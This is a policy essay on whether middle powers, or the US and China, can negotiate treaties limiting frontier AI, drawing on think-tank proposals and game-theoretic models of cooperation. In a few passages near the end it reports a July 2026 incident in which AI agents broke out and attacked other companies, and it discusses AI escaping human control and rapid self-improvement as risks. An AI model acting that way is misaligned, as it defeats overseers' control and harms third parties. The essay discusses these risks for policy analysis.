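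The United States would not need to press the Netherlands so hard if it could do without Dutch cooperation, which suggests that the Dutch have some leverage. The dispute can also be read as proof of Dutch weakness, since a government that must fight to control its own exports is far from being able to use them against Washington. The Dutch probably have enough leverage to win concessions on export rules, but it would take far more to make the United States limit its own AI development. That is why supporters of a treaty want many countries to act at once.

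### A treaty designed to start without the superpowers

The most detailed published plan for such a treaty comes from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. They aim to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, and they do not assume that any superpower will cooperate at first. An earlier paper in the same project, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, explains why they think middle powers have to act. In their view, once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, until its systems give it decisive power over every other country. A middle power that cannot compete would then have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respected its sovereignty.

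The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Until then, nobody would have to impose penalties. This minimum participation clause lets governments show that they are willing to act without taking on the treaty's obligations before enough others have joined. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together would just pass both thresholds, while neither the United States nor China could do so alone.

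The proposal is designed to work alongside a separate verification system, such as the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It adds a way to push countries into that system. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. The treaty would also set red lines for dangerous research, each with a penalty. As a country crossed more of them, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes, and finally to complete economic isolation. Acting together would make the penalties predictable and spread any retaliation across the coalition.

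In extreme cases, members would recognise dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so a country could claim a right of self-defence. This is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would struggle to describe a training run in Texas as an armed attack. The coalition could not change the Charter for countries outside it, and it would be threatening force against two nuclear powers.

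The plan depends on the superpowers eventually changing their minds. The more countries joined, the more a superpower would lose by staying outside. Either superpower could then badly damage its rival by joining the coalition, so each would have a reason to join first. The plan's designers concede that timing is critical. If leaders in Washington or Beijing believed superintelligence was only a few years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance to win.

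Leicht calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take for middle powers to restrain the United States, and thinks it shows that they can't. In Leicht's view, the plan can't be reversed once it begins, and any member that defects stands to gain a great deal. Washington could, for example, offer one country lower tariffs and guaranteed access to American models if it left. The remaining members would then have less leverage and face more of the retaliation, so the next offer would be more tempting. Supporters have suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but these would make governments more reluctant to join.

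Middle powers have shown little sign of wanting to go this far. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership. They will share information about frontier risks, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). This work is useful and requires little of either country, but it puts no pressure on anyone.

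### Access to AI or restraint of it

Many researchers want middle powers to use their leverage to get access to AI rather than to slow it down. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, opens with a cautionary example from that year. Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restrictions.

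The Carnegie researchers describe four scenarios, based on how fast frontier AI progresses and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies have systems that nobody else can copy, and Washington restricts access to them. "Transform or Die" presumably combines fast progress with a small gap, so that most countries can get powerful AI but must reorganise quickly to keep up. Slower progress with a large gap would lead to "Tiered Access", where countries would depend on whatever access they were allowed. "Adopt for Advantage", with slow progress and a small gap, would reward countries that use widely available AI well.

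Winter-Levy and colleagues expect leverage over the supply chain to help in almost all these futures, especially those where AI threatens middle powers most. How far the best models are ahead of cheap ones matters a great deal for an international agreement. If only a few American companies can build the best systems, there are few developers to restrain, but the United States has a large lead to protect. If cheap models are almost as good, that lead is worth less, but a treaty has to cover far more countries and threatening to withhold chips is less effective.

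Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has a similar aim. It argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that middle powers together can preserve "meaningful technological agency", including a real choice between the two suppliers. This aim conflicts with the treaty plan, because a government can hardly threaten to withhold chipmaking machines to keep its access to American models while also restricting imports of those models. Seeking access is also easier to defend to voters than the treaty plan, because the country that takes the risk gets the benefits.

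### Whether these countries are already too dependent

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are "already dangerously dependent" on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If he is right, a coalition of smaller nations might break up at the first serious threat, even if its position in the supply chain seemed strong.

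Recent events give him some support. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Reuters saw a draft US letter addressed to 35 countries that had joined Pax Silica or signed a related American statement on AI. The letter warned that they could not also join China's AI framework. A month later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used his first UN speech to call for global AI rules that Trump rejects and to announce that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). A government that needs American help to defend itself has to be careful how hard it pushes for rules that the US president opposes.

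The best reply is that the dependence is mutual. Forethought expects much of the economic value of AI to arise outside the United States, because most of the other things AI needs to be useful are there. The more a country uses American AI, the more its suppliers lose if Washington cuts it off. This is a good answer to the fear that middle powers have no bargaining power, but it helps the treaty plan less, because a country that has built its economy around American AI would also suffer more from a break.

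Dependence also matters less for work that threatens nobody. Middle powers can draft a text, train inspectors and learn to test frontier models without an embargo. The seven countries that proposed talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva did not need to control a supply chain to do so. Both great powers might tolerate such work within limits. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung expects Washington to reject arrangements that help countries aligned with China to undermine American interests, and Beijing to reject those that lock in Western advantages. That leaves some room for a coalition, but perhaps not for one that restricts frontier AI.

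In a March report, Chatham House (2026) described coordination as close to impossible under present conditions, but advised states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis that might change those conditions. A text that Washington and Beijing had ignored for years might then be the only one ready, though they would still have to accept it. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, and added that Britain would need the support of the United States and China.

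## The view that talks are enough and a binding agreement is premature or unwise

Britain is unlikely to get American support for anything binding. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected international rules on AI, although it is willing to talk about the risks. Some researchers also prefer talks to a treaty, because they worry that binding limits would harm whichever country obeys them, or that bargaining over limits would spoil useful technical discussions. Others would welcome a binding agreement but doubt that the United States or China will accept one until a crisis makes inaction more damaging.

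### The US administration's objections

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy explained in February why the administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI. He argued that AI governance must be local because people in different places have different needs, and that international bodies would bring bureaucracy and centralised control. He also thought that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

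Most of these objections are to a global regulator. They matter much less for a treaty that limits only the largest training runs and leaves each country to govern how its people use AI. The point about established companies is harder to dismiss. For example, the 2025 draft agreement's limit on chip clusters would burden small firms too.

Trump talks more about competition with China. He accepts that AI needs some regulation but thinks that winning would help address the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). At the UN in September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management,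 but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

The administration is willing to regulate AI when the target is China. Days before that speech, the US Commerce Department issued new licensing rules for data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep Chinese companies from using American chips there. The administration objects mainly to limits on American developers. It also accepts some non-binding cooperation. The United States endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary arrangements.

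### Whether limits hurt the side that keeps them

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, welcomes talks but warns against signing anything. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, fears that a country could cheat on an agreement, or leave it openly and build whatever it liked while its former partners were still organised around the old limits. It wants the talks to work like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, which kept the two sides in contact during crises without limiting their weapons.

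The institute's example of a country openly leaving an agreement comes from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. By the institute's account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty's limits.

The history is less damaging to treaties than this suggests. Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, as Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936 and the other navies had time to respond. The United States reacted slowly. Congress had also refused for years to pay for all the ships the treaty allowed, so the limits can hardly have held back American shipbuilding. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War during the Second World War, blamed the country's lack of preparation on Congress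 and the president, not on the follow-up naval treaty of 1930, though he was not a neutral judge because he had led the American delegation that negotiated it.

Some evidence supports the institute's view. Japan kept building warships while the United States and Britain cut back, and some scholars think American restraint tempted Japan into a naval race, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*. But much of that restraint might have happened without a treaty. Costlow, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, points out that the limits matched where American, British and Japanese politics were already heading. From 1919 Britain budgeted for its military on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years.

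Costlow's point weakens the claim that the treaty did the harm, but it doesn't help the case for an AI treaty. He argues that arms control usually cannot create political support for limits where none exists. If he is right, a better text will do little to change Trump's mind.

The institute's example of hidden cheating, the secret Soviet programme to make biological weapons after the 1972 ban, supports its case better. It is a strong argument against an AI agreement that nobody can check, but less so against one with inspectors. The institute replies that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because the number of parameters in a model, the adjustable numbers inside it, is a poor guide to what it can do. But the 2025 draft counts chips and computing operations. These measures are also imperfect, because algorithms improve, but a very large data centre is much easier to find than a parameter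 count. The institute's objection is more convincing for research on algorithms, where permitted and forbidden work might look the same from outside.

The best reply to the institute is that secretly building an AI system it cannot control would endanger the cheating country along with everyone else, whereas secretly building a better battleship would give it an advantage. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, holds that an international agreement is now in every country's rational interest, as happened with nuclear risks (Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026)). This argument works only if governments believe in the danger. A government that trusted its own engineers to control the system would still be tempted to cheat.

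In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive gives a different reason for doing without a treaty. If Chinese companies advance largely by training their models on the output of American ones, the United States could slow both countries' progress by slowing its own public releases. The writer admits that this is speculation and that Chinese laboratories have invented important techniques themselves. Those laboratories would probably continue to advance, though more slowly, so the United States would still need China's agreement.

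### Keeping the talks technical

At their May meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments not to treat the dialogue as a negotiation. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, their essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposes regular exchanges between technical experts from government agencies.

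The experts would discuss a short list of risks that both countries can treat as engineering problems. The list MacCarthy and Schonander suggest covers cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would compare how they test models before release and how they keep them under control afterwards. They could also work on the security of open-source models.

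MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to the most capable American models out of the talks. They also would not let Washington use the talks to press China to give up open-source models. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had built some trust. Any plan for global AI rules would have to proceed separately.

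Under this approach, each government would adopt a safeguard because it saw the benefit for itself, without asking for anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander model this on the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. They think each leader considered this restraint a good idea anyway, so the governments only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to combine senior officials with experts, to avoid repeating a May 2024 meeting in Geneva. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch pulled the discussion towards politics and trade. The R Street Institute also criticizes China for sending diplomats, and it thought Washington was making the same mistake in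 2026 by putting the Treasury Secretary in charge.

Better delegations would probably help, but the mismatch may have reflected different priorities. If Beijing cared most about American chip controls, it had good reason to send people who could argue about them, and Chinese engineers might have been given the same instructions.

Other specialists want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a way to manage crises, with red lines in areas like AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much from the next phase.

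MacCarthy and Schonander's own plan suits only safeguards that each country would want anyway. Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make a pathogen, so neither needs a promise from the other before trying to prevent it. Slowing AI development is different, because each government might accept a slower pace only if the other did too. Talks that rule out an exchange of promises cannot solve that problem. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for red lines eventually, but they say the parties should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms", which leaves it unclear what the trust would be for.

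Supporters of a treaty can still back the technical talks, since two governments that disagree about what a model can do are unlikely to agree on limits for it. The risk is that leaders will point to the talks as proof that they are already dealing with the problem.

### Waiting for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the reasons for Chatham House's advice to prepare for an AI crisis. They say the United States has no incentive to limit its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. They also argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training processes. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht adds that oversight of China's chip imports would extend even to smuggled chips.

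The United States has at least one reason to want a deal that the account of American incentives leaves out. An agreement might restrain Chinese developers, which a domestic law cannot do. So far, though, American leaders have preferred to try to win the race.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could change these calculations by making the consequences of inaction unacceptable and giving officials temporary authority to overcome the usual vetoes. They compare three past crises.

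| Crisis | International result | Why, according to Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | A new Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks | All major economies suffered at once, and central banks and the G20 were ready to act |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Very little, though Britain reformed its own crisis response | No international institution had the authority or a prepared mechanism |
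| COVID-19 | A pandemic agreement that is weak or silent on critical points | Governments disputed the origins, blamed each other and had a weak World Health Organization |

Basel III, the most successful of these cases, is a set of standards that countries put into their own laws, not a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues also mention the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to binding conventions, but the ones that followed within months dealt with reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. Neither outcome comes close to limiting how powerful a technology countries may build.

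They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear and it hurts all the major powers about equally. It also helps if the experts involved are widely trusted and suitable institutions already exist. An AI failure that froze banks everywhere might meet these conditions. But if an American system damaged Chinese power stations, Beijing might well take it for an attack.

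The OpenAI hacking incident of July 2026 was far smaller than the crises they have in mind. Even so, governments reacted differently to the danger. Before the UN General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, but the United States and China withheld their support (Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

### What governments could prepare

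Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments draft treaties now, in modules that negotiators could adapt to whatever crisis occurs. They point to an American-led draft on phasing down a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. They also propose that governments agree on red lines in advance, so that crossing one triggers a planned response.

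Other preparations are more practical. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would get formal powers to act in an emergency. Companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. Diplomats would set up private channels between capitals. Investigators from different countries would prepare to establish the cause of an incident together, so that rival governments did not blame each other.

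Much of this is useful even if no treaty follows. The draft treaties are harder to prepare, because Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree beforehand on the main obligations and, in general terms, on enforcement, which is a large part of what they think governments cannot do at present. They would postpone the most difficult questions, including how to share the burden, until governments approve the treaty. In a crisis, negotiators would start with a better text but would still have to settle those questions under pressure.

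### If the crisis comes too late

The most serious objection is that the world may not get a second chance. Extreme AI risks could have consequences "too catastrophic and irreversible to learn from", according to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), which summarises a proposal for a global compact. Governments could rewrite the rules for banks after 2008 because they and most of the banks had survived, but they could not recall a dangerous AI model once people had copied it around the world.

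A crisis might also make cooperation harder. *mikko's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which a Chinese laboratory's AI starts improving itself so fast that it could become strategically decisive within hours or days. Rival governments might think they had to act before it was too late. Such a crisis could be harder to defuse than the Cuban missile crisis, because proving that AI development has stopped is much harder than removing missiles from an island.

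Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer an agreement before any disaster, so they do not really dispute that waiting is dangerous. If an early agreement is impossible, preparing for a crisis is clearly better than doing nothing, but it does not make waiting safe. Their plan needs a crisis bad enough to frighten both Washington and Beijing but mild enough to leave them time to negotiate, and nobody can choose what kind of crisis comes first.

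## When an agreement needs every leading state

Waiting for the United States and China makes sense only if other countries can achieve little without them. How much they can achieve depends on how countries' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983) examined this for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them, in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Economists had usually assumed that only the total effort matters. That is roughly true of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. But a dyke that several farmers build along a river protects them only as well as its lowest stretch, so it is a "weakest-link" good. The search for a vaccine is a "best-shot" problem, because once one laboratory succeeds, the failures of the others hardly matter.

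These differences also affect free riding. In theory, people should free ride least on a weakest-link good, because anyone who slacks reduces their own protection too, and most on a best-shot good, because they can wait for someone else to succeed. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for both predictions in the laboratory. A great power therefore has the least reason to free ride in weakest-link problems, where its absence does the most damage, but it may still stay out because it distrusts the others.

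### One leader or several

The idea that cooperation needs a leader comes largely from the study of the world economy. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that a stable world economy is a public good, which countries undersupply unless one dominant state has an interest in providing it. The main examples were late Victorian Britain and the United States in the decades around 1950. This argument became the "theory of hegemonic stability". Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes it as the view that strong regimes develop more easily when one state dominates. Regimes here are the rules and institutions that states expect each other to follow.

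Two examples are weak evidence for a general rule, and later work narrowed the theory considerably. Keohane argued that a regime can outlast the dominance of the state that built it, because governments that expect to deal with each other for years have reason to maintain it. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) rejected the assumption that states cannot act collectively. If a few large states each gain more from their joint effort than they put into it, they can supply the good together without a single leader. *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa, 1989) recounts how critics also questioned whether free trade, the theory's main case, is a public good.

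Snidal's argument is more useful for AI than Keohane's, because AI has no established regime to preserve but two states could make a deal. Those two states would probably also need an institution. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a small group of great powers can stabilise the world together only if some institution shapes its members' behaviour. Without one, they face distrust, poor information and broken promises.

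Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, consider whether great powers might be what economists call a "privileged group", states that would pay for AI safety because they gain enough from it themselves. The researchers think this could happen, for example through safety standards that also protect a country's technological lead. They warn that if each great power acts alone, competition between them may still speed up the AI race.

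### A treaty that has to enforce itself

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asks how many states will join a treaty when nobody can force them to. In one version of the model, all states are alike. Those that sign choose what is best for them as a group and keep their promises, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

Suppose there are ten states. Each state that holds back loses 10 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. No state would hold back alone, because it would lose 7 overall. If all ten held back, each would gain 30 and lose 10, for a net gain of 20.

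| States that hold back | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders |

With only three signatories, each would lose 1, so they would do better to drop the restraint. With four, each gains 2, and none wants to leave, because the other three would then give up and the state that left would get nothing. But a fifth state has no reason to join, since it gets 12 outside and would get only 5 inside. The treaty therefore stops at four members, and the ten states together get 80 instead of a possible 200. Economists say that such a treaty has internal stability (no member wants to leave) and external stability (no outsider wants to join). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes both conditions.

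In this model, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it gives each state. Here, 10 divided by 3 rounds up to 4. If each state's restraint gave every state only 1.1, all ten would sign, but each would gain only 1. If it gave every state 8, only two would sign, although full cooperation would leave each state with 70. Barrett's most discouraging result is therefore that the most states sign when they have the least to gain from cooperating.

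According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett's result still holds with two separate agreements when there are many countries. One AI bloc around Washington and another around Beijing would probably still face the free-rider problem.

### Two large states

The two leading AI powers matter far more than most states. Suppose two of the ten states are large, so restraint by either gives every state 8, and a state that holds back still gives up 10. A large state that held back alone would end up 2 worse off. If both held back, each would gain 16 and end up 6 better off. Neither would want to leave, because the other would then stop holding back too. Snidal had this kind of small group in mind. Kindleberger's single leader would need to gain more from its own restraint than it gave up, as it would if that restraint gave every state 12.

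These numbers are a reason to let Washington and Beijing go first, since they can make a worthwhile deal without anyone else. Barrett finds that two states can always sustain cooperation in this kind of game, while even three may be too many. But that doesn't mean other states must wait. When benefits simply add up, the great powers make an agreement more valuable but aren't essential to it. Four of the small states could sign their own treaty and gain 2 each, while the large states rode free.

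The example also gives no reason to expect other states to follow. Once the two large states hold back, the other eight get 16 each even if they do nothing. Scher and colleagues predicted that nearly all other states would join a US–China coalition, and climate diplomacy offers some precedent for this hope. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) mentions a common view that the US–China announcement on emissions was meant to spur less motivated countries. But in Barrett's model, followers need a further reason, such as a reward for joining or a penalty for staying out.

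### When one defector spoils the result

The problem changes if a single dangerous AI system would cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Suppose all ten states can build one. If all of them hold back, each keeps 20. If one builds the system, it gets 0 and the other nine lose 10 each. Either all ten will hold back or none will, because a state that trusts the others will hold back, since 20 is better than 0, while a state that expects even one other to build should build too, to avoid losing 10.

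Every state that can build the system must join such an agreement, because restraint by the others cannot make up for it if one stays out. This does not mean the great powers must lead. They need a reason to trust each other, and a third country might help provide one by drafting the text or supplying inspectors. The trust would also have to survive changes of government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that elections often disrupt safety policies, because new leaders may put competitiveness ahead of cooperation.

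However, these numbers hold only if a defector gains nothing. If one state expected a lasting military advantage worth 25 from racing while the others held back, it would race. Much of the argument about an AI race is about how large that advantage would be.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people overestimate the incentive to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two states does better by racing whatever the other does. They then change the payoffs for two reasons. A race would be worse for both sides than its supporters admit, because it would increase several catastrophic risks, including loss of control and preventive war. Winning might also bring less than total dominance, because a rival could steal the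 leader's model or sabotage its data centres. With these changes, a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. It still does better to race if its rival races, so each state still needs to trust the other to hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends heavily on how much governments fear losing control. If they think it would be terrible enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it less, both race, especially if they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may be willing to pause if they trust each other. The leader may also pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it.

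Diplomacy can help most when both states would pause if each trusted the other. It would hardly be needed if both wanted to pause anyway, and would be unlikely to work if both preferred to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Roussel and colleagues' model does not measure the gap in months, so we cannot use it to judge whether a seven-month gap is small enough to make both sides race.

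Gan (2026) similarly concludes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that two AI powers both benefit if both pause, but that a race between them is also stable. A leader that paused alone would have more time than its lead suggests before the follower caught up, because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader. In Gan's example, which uses assumed numbers, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, so the leader would still lose its lead after a year.

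### What a participation clause changes

A minimum participation clause can make it less risky to promise restraint first. If a treaty binds nobody until every capable state has ratified it, an early signatory won't be bound to hold back while a capable state outside the treaty pushes ahead. Middle powers could write a treaty that takes effect only once the United States and China ratify it, ratify it themselves and wait. The wait might be long, and each of those two countries would have a veto. The clause also doesn't stop a member from ratifying and then cheating.

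The clause works less well when benefits add up and outsiders can free ride. Suppose the ten equal states agree that their treaty will start only when all ten have joined. A state that would have received 27 by staying out while nine others held back now gets nothing, so it should prefer to join and get 20. But the other nine could still gain 17 each by going ahead without it, so the holdout can expect them to rewrite the clause. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the states making it would carry it out, and by that test the clause works for at most four states here. Most treaties attract more parties than their clauses require, so Barrett suspects that these clauses usually help states coordinate but do little to stop free riding.

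Penalties for outsiders can bring in more states. In the example with ten equal states, once four have signed, any further state is 7 worse off inside the treaty than outside it. A trade penalty worth more than 7 would therefore make the other six join. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade sanctions in this way, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such deterrent. The export controls in the 2025 draft agreement serve the same purpose. But the penalty must not cost the members more than they gain from the treaty, and punishing the United States would cost a coalition of middle powers far more than punishing a small country would.

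### An uncertain danger line

Fear of a shared disaster might persuade states to cooperate even without penalties. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), Barrett considers a threshold beyond which catastrophe follows. If countries know where the threshold is, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can easily keep them from crossing it. This holds even if they are unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation normally collapses if they are unsure where the threshold is.

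In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) confirmed this pattern in the laboratory. Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the amount of uncertainty. Players formed groups of ten, and each had €20 to protect and another €11 to buy up to twenty chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. Players could first propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15.

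When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the number was between 145 and 155, four of ten did. No group succeeded with the wider ranges of 140 to 160, 135 to 165 and 100 to 200.

The collapse makes sense given what an extra chip was worth. With a known threshold of 150, ten players who gave 15 chips each would just reach it, and anyone who kept back a €1 chip would lose €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduced the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. That was worth about 15 cents to the player who bought it, plus the 5 cents that every chip paid. Nobody had a selfish reason to spend €1 to get 20 cents, although the chip was worth about €2 to the whole group. With the narrowest range, an extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by nine or ten points, which made it worth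 buying.

A later warning helps only if it is precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played ten rounds with a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it lay between $108 and $132. The warning increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, but did not reliably prevent it. A vaguer warning of $84 to $156 did not have this effect.

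For AI, nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. The designers of the 2025 draft chose its limit of 10²⁴ operations, and danger might begin well above or below that. A treaty can make such a limit binding, but governments that doubt it will be tempted to exceed it slightly. Hurlstone and colleagues report that players who face an uncertain threshold tend to pledge less than they propose for the group, and then to contribute less than they pledged. Governments have tools that these players lacked, such as inspections and sanctions, so the experiments are better evidence about voluntary promises than about a treaty with enforcement.

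Uncertainty can encourage restraint. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can count on winning. An agreement has the best chance if governments are fairly sure where the danger begins but quite unsure whether they would gain from racing.

### Which AI problems need every leading state

An agreement not to build a dangerous system looks most like a weakest-link problem, at least if one such system could do damage worldwide. For now the two leading AI powers must join, but more states would have to as the computing power needed for a given capability fell.

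The misuse of open models combines several kinds of problem. Preventing the release of a dangerous model is again a weakest-link problem, because one company in one country can undo everyone else's caution. Defence depends partly on the best effort by any one country, because if one country discovers and publishes a good way to detect AI-assisted cyberattacks, everyone can use it. Protecting hospitals and power grids is mostly work that each country does for itself. Blomquist and colleagues note, however, that safety methods and AI capabilities often advance together, so a country might keep a useful discovery secret to stay ahead of its rivals.

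Rules for conduct in war mostly do more good with each army that follows them. Each army that keeps humans in control of its weapons may spare some civilians, even if Russia's army does not do the same. A treaty without the great powers could therefore do some good, particularly among states that do not expect to fight one of them. A government that expects such a fight might refuse limits that its enemy rejects. Nuclear safety depends more on the least careful state, because a single mistaken launch could start a catastrophic war. An agreement to keep AI away from launch decisions would therefore need every nuclear-armed state.

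Product standards need the great powers least. A country that requires companies to test medical AI protects its own patients even if other countries do not. Blomquist and colleagues point out that rules for nuclear, aviation and food safety often began at the national or regional level and spread later. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, led to safety improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. A large market gives a government more influence over companies, but no single state has to take part.

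Better evidence could change which agreements need every leading state. If tests and accidents showed that defenders could usually contain an AI system that had escaped human control, restraint by some countries would be useful even if others did not hold back. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 showed that AI agents can break out and attack other companies, but not that one system could threaten the whole world.

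It would also help to know how much military advantage a lead of several months in AI brings, and how easily rivals could steal the leading models. If the advantage were small or theft were easy, governments would have less reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Such weak security makes a lasting lead less likely, though AI might also improve defences.

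The number of capable states is easier to observe. If a third country began training models near the frontier, a deal between the United States and China would no longer be enough. Barnett also warns that the two powers may find it harder to bring in their allies if more countries stop aligning clearly with either of them.

Roussel and colleagues' model depends on leaders' beliefs, which are harder to measure. Their paper cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is only indirect evidence of what Trump or Xi would accept, and Trump's public statements in 2026 mostly suggest that he would not accept such a limit.

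## Treaties made without the largest states, and what they achieved

Trump's opposition would matter less if a treaty could change American behaviour without an American signature. The best test is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them or comes too close. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

### How other countries banned landmines

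Governments first tried to deal with mines through the CCW, the consensus forum where the talks on autonomous weapons failed in November 2026. They could not agree in Vienna in the autumn of 1995, but in Geneva in May 1996 they settled on a protocol that restricts mines without banning them. For example, mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves after a set time. Dozens of governments already wanted a full ban, but the consensus rule limited them to what the most reluctant state would accept.

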